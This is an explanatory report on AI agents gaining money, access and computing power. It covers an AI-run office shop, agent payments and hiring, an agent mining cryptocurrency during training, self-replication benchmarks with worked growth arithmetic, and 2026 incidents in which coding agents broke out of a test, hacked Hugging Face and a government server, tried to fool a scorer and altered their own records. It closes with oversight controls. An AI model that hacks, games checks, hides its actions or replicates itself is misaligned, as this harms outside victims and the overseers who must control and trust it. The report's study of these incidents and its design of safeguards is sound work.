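In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge, some stackable baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent was a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius. It started with some money and instructions to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

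Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over the office chat system. It could search the web and keep notes. Its contact with the outside economy was partly staged, since its email tool could not send real emails and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling it. Andon Labs also supplied people to restock the fridge for an hourly fee.

The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It tried to sell Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

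Customers also talked Claudius into losing money. Anthropic's employees persuaded it to hand out discount codes, and others then cited those codes to get it to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. The cubes had started as one employee's joke and become a craze. Claudius quoted prices for them without checking what they cost, and the shop's steepest loss came from buying a large number of metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. When an employee asked why it offered a 25 per cent staff discount when 99 per cent of its customers were staff, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

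Here people persuaded the AI, unlike in the persuasion experiments, where an AI persuaded people, and they lost nothing by trying repeatedly. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to agree. Claudius still refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions to make harmful substances, so it was apparently much firmer in refusing dangerous requests than bad deals.

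Claudius also malfunctioned in ways that customers had not caused. On 31 March it invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee and, when a real employee corrected it, threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not explain what had caused this behaviour.

### An AI chief executive and fewer losses

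Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, look up suppliers in a web browser, keep records on customers and collect payment before placing an order. It still had no way to pay suppliers itself, so a person had to approve every purchase. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

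Loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by the end. Anthropic gives much of the credit to routine procedures, such as making Claudius research costs and delivery times before quoting them. But the company had also changed the model, the tools and the instructions, and employees had grown tired of haggling, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from a better model.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Each refund or credit cost the shop the full price of an item. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks they had the same blind spots.

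Most of the remaining failures involved authority. A product engineer proposed agreeing in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague mentioned a 1958 American law that bans trading in onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to employ anyone. An employee also claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted to name the chief executive "Big Dawg". Claudius believed it and, after further confusion, announced that a member of staff called Mihir was the company's real chief executive. The project's human overseers had to take the post back.

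Anthropic's staff were unusually mischievous customers, but according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026), people also quickly manipulated the agent in a test in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom.

### A shop with human employees

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a household goods shop in San Francisco with an AI agent called Luna in charge. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reported that Luna decides what to sell and how much to charge. Andon Labs has since opened cafés that are run the same way. A lead agent runs each business, and other agents under it handle purchasing, customers and deliveries.

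The agents also hire people. Fortune (2026) reported that when a café needed a barista, its lead agent advertised the job, screened the applications, interviewed people by telephone and made the offers. Luna recruited two full-time workers for the shop in the same way. Shopifreaks' *Andon labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment* (2026) notes that Andon Labs formally employs them, so a company with human owners is responsible for their wages. Andon Labs has also built in protections for its workers.

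The shop's takings could not have supported those wages. *When an AI agent opens a new store*, a piece from the shop's first months, put its total revenue at $2,000. Even at the $10 an hour that Claudius had offered its security officer, two people working 40 hours a week would cost:

2 × 40 × $10 = $800 a week

The revenue would have covered two and a half weeks, not counting rent or stock. Many new shops lose money at first, so this early figure is weak evidence of how Luna will do eventually. Backlund, one of Andon Labs' founders, said that Luna could do each of a shopkeeper's tasks separately but that "a strategic element" might be missing.

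### Paying and hiring on someone's behalf

An agent can pay for things in several ways, which differ in how much control they give the model. In the arrangement used for Claudius, the agent finds a product and a person pays. A business can instead give the agent a payment card, or a payment service can hold the card details and release money only for purchases that meet set conditions. The census of agent tools found a growing number of payment tools.

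Spending limits work best when the bank or payment service enforces them, because an agent can lose an instruction, as Yue's OpenClaw agent apparently did. An agent limited to $50 per purchase, with no overall limit, could still spend $5,000 by making 100 purchases. A monthly limit would prevent this, but the agent could still spend the whole amount on something useless. *Most consumers aren't ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another safeguard: giving each agent its own identity and login details that expire when the task ends. If a payment goes wrong, the company can then tell which agent made it and what permission that agent had.

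Hiring can be almost as simple as buying. On online marketplaces for freelance work, a client describes a job, pays through the site and may never speak to the worker. An agent with access to a company's account could use such a site to send the freelance inspector to Birch's warehouse, and the inspector might not know that an AI had placed the order. A freelancer can do things the agent cannot, such as photograph the stock. Unlike a rented server, though, a freelancer can also ask questions, refuse the job or telephone the company.

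Most people say they want to approve what an agent buys. Pogorelec reports that 37 per cent of North American consumers surveyed by Okta, which sells login and identity software, were ready to let AI act for them. This figure includes both people who would let AI make final decisions and people who would hand over only routine or unimportant ones. For most uses, willingness rose above 50 per cent if people could approve or undo the action. *Are we finally starting to trust agents?* (Hale, 2026) reports that one in ten consumers already trust agents to complete transactions without their approval. The same research found that 74 per cent trusted a personal AI agent more than their best friend, so general trust is a poor guide to whether people would let an agent spend their money.

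Both surveys measured attitudes, and people may be less cautious in practice, as OpenClaw's spread suggests. Even if only one consumer in ten lets an agent make purchases without approval, shops and fraudsters would have a great many people to target.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

Anthropic suggested that future models might learn to run businesses through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent can pick up other habits during such training. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how they built ROME, an agent mainly for programming, and what happened on the training machines.

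Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's servers. The traffic included attempts to reach the company's internal network and activity that looked like cryptocurrency mining (running calculations to earn digital coins). The team first suspected an outside intruder or a badly configured server. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals, and the researchers found that their times matched training episodes in which the agent had been running code.

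The agent had used some of the processors provided for training to mine cryptocurrency. In the case the researchers considered most striking, it had also opened a remote-access connection to a computer outside the company, which could have let traffic past the firewall. Its tasks required neither action, and neither helped to complete them. The mining slowed the training, raised its cost and exposed the company to legal trouble. In response, the team wrote new training examples to teach the agent to respect such boundaries.

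Mining turns computing power into money, so this is the clearest case so far of an agent starting to convert one resource into another without being asked. The researchers call the episodes "instrumental side effects" of training, which suggests that the mining served some further goal. Their records show that the agent started the mining but are much weaker evidence of why. The team had trained its model on code from about a million public projects, and the model may have learned to mine from that code, as it learned to sort a list. Mining would have given the agent a usable resource only if the coins went to an account the agent could access later.

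The way the behaviour was discovered is worrying, whatever the agent's motive. The cloud company's firewall gave the first warning, and the researchers' training metrics had not revealed a problem. A team with weaker network monitoring might have noticed only a larger electricity bill.

### What RepliBench measures

An agent with money and computing power could in principle use them to run more copies of itself. The UK AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a set of tests, to measure the abilities this would require. The model has to obtain its own weights, get computing power, start a copy on it and keep the copy running. The tests include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial companies make on new customers.

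AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The models were best at the early stages (obtaining money and computing power) and worse at starting a copy of themselves and keeping it going. A chart in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows a similar pattern for two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which did well at obtaining computing power and had mixed results on the rest.

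A score of 60 per cent does not mean that a model has a 60 per cent chance of copying itself, because the tasks are simplified and a real attempt would have to complete all the stages in order without anyone noticing. If there were four stages and a model had an independent 60 per cent chance at each, it would get through all four about 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). A real agent could improve its chances by retrying after some failures, but other failures would alert somebody. AISI considered success in real conditions unlikely.

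Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed two studies of self-replication with conflicting results. One reported that models could replicate, while the RepliBench paper found that they could not fully do so. The reviewers therefore rated the evidence "speculative", their lowest grade. Neither study had shown a model replicating for long without human help while also finding resources and avoiding detection. The review was published in October 2026 but covers models only up to mid-2025.

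*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported that by May 2026 some newer models could complete the whole process against simple test targets. In October, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman found that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026). Much smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026. These models might soon afterwards be able to spread across cheap household devices such as television boxes.

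Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the tests were easier than the real world because the researchers had removed some security steps. Critics quoted in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) objected that the experiments did not show self-replication, because the controlling model ran on a separate machine. This is a serious objection to any experiment run that way, since switching off the separate machine also stops the copies. It is less reassuring about next year, because the missing step is to move the controlling model onto the devices, and small models are improving quickly.

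### Could copies pay for themselves?

Starting a copy is easier than keeping it running, because somebody has to pay for the computer. The following figures are invented. Suppose that a copy of an agent earns $30 a day from small programming jobs and spends $20 a day on computing power, and that starting another copy costs $200. It can then save enough for a second copy in 20 days:

$30 − $20 = $10 saved a day

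$200 ÷ $10 = 20 days

If the new copy does equally well, there will be four copies after 40 days and eight after 60. In general, the number after *t* days is:

2^(*t* ÷ 20)

That gives 1,024 copies after 200 days and more than a million after 400. Nobody would have to give the agent anything after the first day. But the calculation assumes that the millionth copy finds customers as easily as the first and that nobody ever closes an account.

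Competition would slow the growth first. Suppose that customers will spend $3,000 a day in total on the jobs the copies can do. The first 100 copies can earn $30 each, but 150 copies would earn only $20 each, which just covers their costs:

$3,000 ÷ 150 = $20

The growth would stop at 150 copies even if nobody tried to stop it. In practice it would stop sooner, because human freelancers and other companies' agents would compete for the same work.

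Identity checks make each new copy more expensive. If a cloud provider or payment service requires a real person behind every account, the agent might have to pay someone to open one. If that person charged $200, each copy would cost $400 instead of $200 and take 40 days to save for. The copies could avoid this by sharing one account, but the provider could then shut them all down by closing it.

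Account closures do the most damage, because a copy that loses its account before day 20 leaves no successor. Suppose that each copy has a 3.4 per cent chance of closure every day and loses its savings when it happens. About half the copies survive for 20 days:

0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.50

Each survivor then starts one new copy, so the total stays the same on average. If closures are any more frequent, the copies die out. They could protect their savings by keeping them in a shared fund elsewhere. A hundred copies would then save $1,000 a day, enough to replace five, so they could withstand closures of up to 5 per cent a day. But they would all depend on whoever held the fund.

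Several obstacles can together stop the growth even if none of them could alone. The table starts with 100 copies and shows how many there would be, on average, once each surviving copy had saved enough to pay for another.

| Conditions | Saved per day | Cost of a new copy | Days needed | Copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacles | $10 | $200 | 20 | 200 |
| Competition cuts earnings to $25 | $5 | $200 | 40 | 200 |
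| Identity checks add $200 per copy | $10 | $400 | 40 | 200 |
| 1 per cent of copies closed each day | $10 | $200 | 20 | 164 |
| All three | $5 | $400 | 80 | 90 |

The number of copies grows in each of the first four cases but falls in the last, because so many copies lose their accounts during the 80 days it takes to save $400. The outcome depends heavily on earnings. If each copy earned $55 a day despite the competition, it would save $35 a day and reach $400 in fewer than 12 days. The 100 copies would then become about 178, even with the same identity checks and account closures.

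Claudius and Luna are weak evidence that an agent could earn a reliable surplus. Claudius needed a lot of human help even in its better months, and Luna's shop took in very little. But both had to deal with physical goods, and an agent selling programming work would not risk over-ordering stock.

Much of this calculation does not apply to an agent that does not pay for its computing power. The replicator that Zhou and Freeman describe would run on other people's devices, so it would need neither customers nor a cloud account. They expect it to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days, but that could still be faster than the 20 days in the invented example. It would also be hard to shut down, because there would be no central account to close. Device owners who knew something was wrong could still unplug or repair their machines.

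AI companies own far more computing power than an agent could save up for, and their agents already use it. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. Such a group would not have to earn $30 a day for computers, because the company would be paying for them.

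## The 2026 incidents in which agents entered systems without permission

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's computers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and Hugging Face was not part of the test.

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' reasoning comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR published in August. It analyses about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote to themselves. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove unpublished information from the report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

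### A hacking test that spread to another company

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to break in and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The instructions ruled out any other approach, but the test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into through the known flaw.

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test. It meant to keep them offline and apart, but some found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the already released GPT-5.6 Sol.

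The agents divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that had little computing budget left and gave them experiments that would probably end their runs. One agent was told to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath".

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day agents broke into the company's servers, then obtained private database records and the login details for several internal systems. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in. The agents also took over computing power that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base.

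Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion by 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, reported no tampering with the company's public models. Hugging Face had rebuilt the affected machines and replaced login details, but did not yet know whose agents were responsible. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI found that copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had also put some private test data into a public dataset.

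OpenAI discovered the activity on 19 July through a security alert, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By then agents had also gained full administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it the next day. Sources told iTnews that OpenAI had noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted (*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May.

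### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that an automated scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and hoped that data at Hugging Face would help.

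Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier runs, and 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or earlier runs for about 30. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and thought the two main motives were often hard to tell apart.

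The agents were wrong about how the test was scored. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have received full marks without accessing Hugging Face.

Many agents knew that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it did. This evidence counts against an early suggestion in Fortune that the models might not have seen their actions as cheating. The same article quoted a Hugging Face employee who had studied the attack as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may well be right, but the agent could have avoided doing damage and still known that it was intruding.

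At least a fifth of the agents wanted to alter the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent did so in small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents aimed to fool the scorer, not people. Agents rarely wrote about avoiding human attention, though one described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code in harmless-sounding terms.

In September, Fortune reported that independent researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a little-used German programming wiki. OpenAI's agents had used the wiki for about two months to exchange advice on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. After moderators started removing these pages in June, an agent shared a way to get around the deletions on a backup page.

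METR's findings about concealment are also less certain than its counts of messages. The investigators could not read millions of words of transcripts in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

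### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government server while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June the agent tried to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then hacked into the server behind a public website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records or kept a way back in.

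The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). He compared the agent to someone who climbs a low fence without being asked. Hollingworth reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) that three other government systems may have been compromised.

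The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also objected to how long OpenAI had taken to report the breach. The company had recorded it internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs, but did not write to Australia until 10 September. It emailed an address meant for security tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent, so the Australian government was responsible for some of the delay. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and dated it to 18 July, a month later than the tabled documents do.

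This agent was not taking a hacking test. A person with the same assignment could have reported that some of the data were not public.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic has disclosed two groups of incidents. The first took place in security exercises. Anthropic had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software.

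Anthropic stressed that the models kept to their exercises, worked alone and never tried to conceal evidence, and that some tried to stop. But the models' mistaken belief that they were in a simulation does not fully explain the attacks. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still attacked.

Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes the second group of incidents, which involved real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one case from July, which Fortune also covered, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called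 the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Sending the tip probably involved no break-in, since police set up such websites to hear from the public. If a detective had believed the tip, the harm would have come through the detective's decisions, as it does in deception.

The table measures each delay from the first intrusion or, for the tip, from its submission.

| Incident | Access at the start | Access gained | Harm | Delay |
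|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | A test environment with tools and computing power | Hugging Face's servers, a Modal customer's computing power, an OpenAI research cluster | Agents accessed private data, and Hugging Face had to rebuild machines | Hugging Face stopped it in about two days. OpenAI noticed after eight and disclosed its role after ten |
| Medicare portal, June | Tools for online research | Internal files and settings on a government server | Agent read non-public data, and the government closed the portal | OpenAI recorded it within 54 days and told Australia after 83. The public heard after 97 |
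| Philadelphia tip, July | Access to the web | Apparently none | A false tip in a murder inquiry, marked as spam | About two months |

### Persistence, gaming or power-seeking

One possible explanation for the Hugging Face attack is that the agents kept trying when they should have given up. OpenAI called the research model "highly-persistent". Before July, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Persistence is also consistent with the behaviour of the Medicare agent, which was refused at one website and forced its way into another. But it does not explain why agents that already had a correct flag failed to submit it.

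A learned habit of gaming evaluations explains that better. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating, such as searching for hidden files or evaluation code, became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced them. A model that has often earned rewards this way might well pay more attention to the scorer than to the task. OpenAI's account has moved toward this explanation. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution". In August it still listed looking up answers as a main cause, but added that many agents had kept attacking because of what they believed about the scorer.

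The case for early power-seeking rests on OpenAI's finding that some agents, once they were working together, stopped considering their own tasks and began pursuing access, information and login details that might be useful to the group. However, several agents knowingly gave up their own runs to help the others, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation but consistent with a wish to make the group more powerful. The Medicare agent apparently kept no access when it left.

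These explanations overlap. Carlsmith argued that power is useful for almost any objective, and an agent that collects passwords to fool a scorer fits his argument, even though its objective is trivial. In Ngo's terms, these agents sought influence as a means to another goal. There is much less evidence that they sought it for its own sake.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a model's own goal. Anthropic defines agentic misalignment as a model pursuing "its own motivation against a user's instructions". OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill, but the agents tried to pass the test by means their instructions forbade. Their behavior meets the definition if it is read broadly, although the goal of passing presumably came from training.

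The transcripts also weaken Thorstad's reply to the power-seeking argument. That reply relied partly on how well language models recognise moral reasons. Many of these agents recognised that the attack was wrong or outside their task, but Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns only rarely limited what the agents did.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Running the test again under different conditions would help distinguish persistence from power-seeking. If agents could report a task as impossible without penalty and still attacked other systems, persistence would be a poor explanation. OpenAI could also tell them, truthfully, that the flag alone was enough. Agents that cared only about their score would then submit it and stop. If some went on collecting passwords after passing the test, kept access that could not help with any task, or hid that access from people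 who had no say in the score, that would be real evidence of power-seeking.

OpenAI found that agents taking ExploitGym could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. A fixed drive for power should not depend so heavily on the setting. But the result does not show whether the behavior came from persistence or from gaming the scorer, because the usual instructions could make a model both more willing to stop and less concerned with the scorer.

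Training records might help distinguish between those two. METR's proposals for investigating such incidents include asking whether the behaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, according to the technology news site The Decoder. METR's investigation at OpenAI covered neither question. It also stopped at 13 July, so its findings about motive may not hold for the following week, when agents took control of the research cluster.

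### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the company a public nuisance under state law and its safety promises deceptive. He called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

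The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each entity would owe:

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

Courts may count violations differently, but on this count the orders and the profits would matter far more to OpenAI than the penalties.

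OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic's disclosures partly support this, but Anthropic reported nothing comparable to 700 agents attacking together. OpenAI's reply does not address the charge that it misled the public about its own record.

Bonta does not have to prove that the agents were seeking power. If they were instead too persistent, or had learned to cheat, his claim that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack might be stronger, because researchers have known about this kind of cheating for a decade.

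### Getting in without a gatekeeper

OpenAI had given the Hugging Face agents tools and computing power for one test. The agents used these to gain access that nobody had granted, and did not have to persuade anyone to let them in. The login details they started with were public, like the finance director's password in the furniture firm's spreadsheet, but that did not entitle the agents to use them.

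Some agents asked for access to private datasets through Hugging Face's ordinary request system, and a few requests were approved. One agent chose a stolen account that looked well established because a request from it would be more likely to succeed, which is a mild form of deception. But the agents got into the company's servers by hacking, not through these requests.

One agent found that it could send email from the computing power the group had taken over, and suggested writing politely to a dataset's owner to ask for access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access, and the first agent dropped the plan, even though both were working with a group that was breaking into computers. Training may have left these models more averse to manipulating people than to hacking, though a single exchange is weak evidence for that.

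Working together made the agents more capable, as one would expect from Carlsmith's entry on coordination. An agent whose computing budget was running out could pass its notes to another with more left. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent would probably not have reached alone.

Most of the persuasion that did occur was between agents. One agent was reluctant to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because it reasoned that its task did not cover them. When another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as authorisation and carried on. The second agent was part of the same attack and had no authority to give permission, whereas the gatekeeper in the AI-box games was a person who had resolved to refuse.

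## What each route requires of those who oversee deployed agents

Where a person has a chance to object to an agent's action depends on the route. A manager can turn down a recommendation, a bank can decline a payment, and a server's owner can reject a login. The job of overseeing a deployed agent is therefore shared by the person who set the task, that person's employer, the company that runs the model, and outside services whose staff may not know that their customer is an AI. In the attack on Hugging Face, one of the attacking agents took another agent's "GO" as permission, and no person had a chance to object.

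| Route | Trace it leaves | Who can see it | Where someone can stop it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, including deception and coercion | The text of the conversation, but no record of its effect on the person | The person, and the company running the model if it keeps transcripts | Before the reply goes out, or when the person decides what to do | Opinions tend to drift back, but a signed contract stands |
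| Delegated access | A log of actions under the agent's account | The account's owner and the service | When setting up the account, or before a particular action | The owner can withdraw access at once and reverse most edits, but cannot recall an email |
| Resource acquisition | Payments, invoices, contracts and cloud bills | The bank, the seller and whoever reads the accounts | At the bank, payment service or cloud provider | The owner can cancel a server, but seldom recovers money already spent |
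| Unauthorised access | Logins and network traffic, unless the agent deletes the records | Mainly the owner of the system it entered | At the login, or where the agent's own network meets the internet | The owner can replace passwords and rebuild machines, but cannot recall copied data |

When an agent gains unauthorised access, someone outside the firm running it is often the first to notice. Hugging Face had stopped the July intrusion days before OpenAI saw its own alert. A firm that runs agents therefore needs a public address for complaints and someone who reads them promptly.

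### Limiting what an agent can reach

Under the rule of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The furniture firm's purchasing assistant has to read stock levels, compare quotes and order materials. The firm can give it an account that allows only those three tasks, with no access to the payroll or email archive and no power to add new suppliers. The firm can then watch the account for a few weeks and remove any permission the assistant has not used.

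Overseers should restrict an agent through the permissions of the account it uses. An agent can lose an instruction, as Yue's apparently did, and restricting its tools often leaves it with too much access. For example, an assistant that browses the web while logged in as a manager has all the manager's access, however modest its task. But a narrow account sometimes blocks legitimate work until somebody widens its permissions, and a busy manager may respond by granting full access.

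Credentials are the passwords, keys and other proofs that let software log in. With short-lived credentials, the agent starts each job without any and requests one from a separate service. The service checks which job the agent is doing and issues a credential that works only for that job and expires after, say, an hour. A credential that the agent copies into its memory file, or that a stranger finds online, is then useless the next day. The Hugging Face attackers started with login details that somebody had left exposed and that still worked. Expiry does not prevent misuse within the hour, and it adds little if the service issues a new credential whenever the agent asks.

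An agent also needs its own identity. If the assistant logs in as the manager, the ordering system records everyone's orders under the manager's name, and the firm cannot lock out the assistant without locking out the manager. The assistant also inherits all the manager's permissions, as Amazon's coding agent inherited an engineer's power to bypass a two-person rule. Separate accounts solve these problems, but they give the firm many more accounts to look after. *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* (Woollaston, 2026) cites a 2025 figure that non-human identities, including those of ordinary software, outnumber people inside organisations by more than 80 to 1. Nobody can review that many by hand, but a firm could give each account a named human owner and an expiry date, so that it lapses unless the owner renews it.

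Spending limits enforced by the bank restrict resource acquisition in the same way, and they should apply to the combined spending of all a firm's agents. A firm can also limit hours of rented computing power, emails per hour, or the number of records an agent can delete before it has to stop.

### Saving people's attention for what they cannot undo

Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands and caught fewer as the prompts accumulated, so a firm should be sparing with prompts. Suppose that the purchasing assistant takes 500 actions a day, and that Anthropic's rough estimate for other agents, that 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, also holds for this one:

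500 × 0.008 = 4

A manager can read four approval requests a day properly. The ordering software should select the actions that need approval by type, because an agent may misjudge its own actions. Most of them would be payments, outgoing messages, permanent deletions, publication and changes to permissions. Each request should state the action's effect in plain words, including, for a payment, who receives the money and how much. The firm can also reduce the number of requests by making more actions reversible. It could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, keep deleted files for 30 days, and ask suppliers for a right to cancel.

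Reviewing actions one at a time, however carefully, can miss problems that arise from their combination. OpenAI describes an example in which each step looked acceptable but the sequence could lead to an outcome that nobody would have approved. It also says that a model working over long periods can learn the blind spots of an approval system and work around them. After incidents of this kind, OpenAI paused its staff's use of a new model and rebuilt its monitoring to look at whole sequences. At the furniture firm, an assistant that may not spend more than £5,000 at a time could split a £12,000 order with Birch into three orders of £4,000. Each order would be within the rules, so a reviewer would notice only by adding them up.

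Logs let overseers add up an agent's orders. The ordering system itself should record the time, account, action and result of each order, and should store the log where the agent cannot edit it. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack wanted to edit their logs. Somebody also has to review the log, or have software check it for a few suspicious patterns, such as orders just under the limit, repeated refusals, or a supplier the firm has never used.

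Monitoring the tools agents use is quicker than reading logs in full. The firm lists the tools each agent has and compares the list with the tools the agent calls. If an assistant that has only read spreadsheets starts using a payment tool, somebody should ask why. Governments can do something similar for the whole market. Stein uses financial transaction tools to show how regulators could monitor what agents are able to do as well as what models write, though this method would miss a bank's private tools.

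Some controls belong to a vendor, who can remove them. Woollaston reports that in June Google disabled a setting that had let websites stop its analytics service from sharing visitors' data with its advertising network. The share of American websites found ignoring visitors' opt-outs then rose from 81 to 87 per cent. An overseer who relies on a vendor's setting needs to check after each update that it still exists.

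### Why a firm needs both limits and checks

Suppose that a check catches 89 per cent of dangerous actions, as Claude Code's classifier did in Anthropic's experiment. An agent attempts ten dangerous actions, and each has an independent 11 per cent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.69

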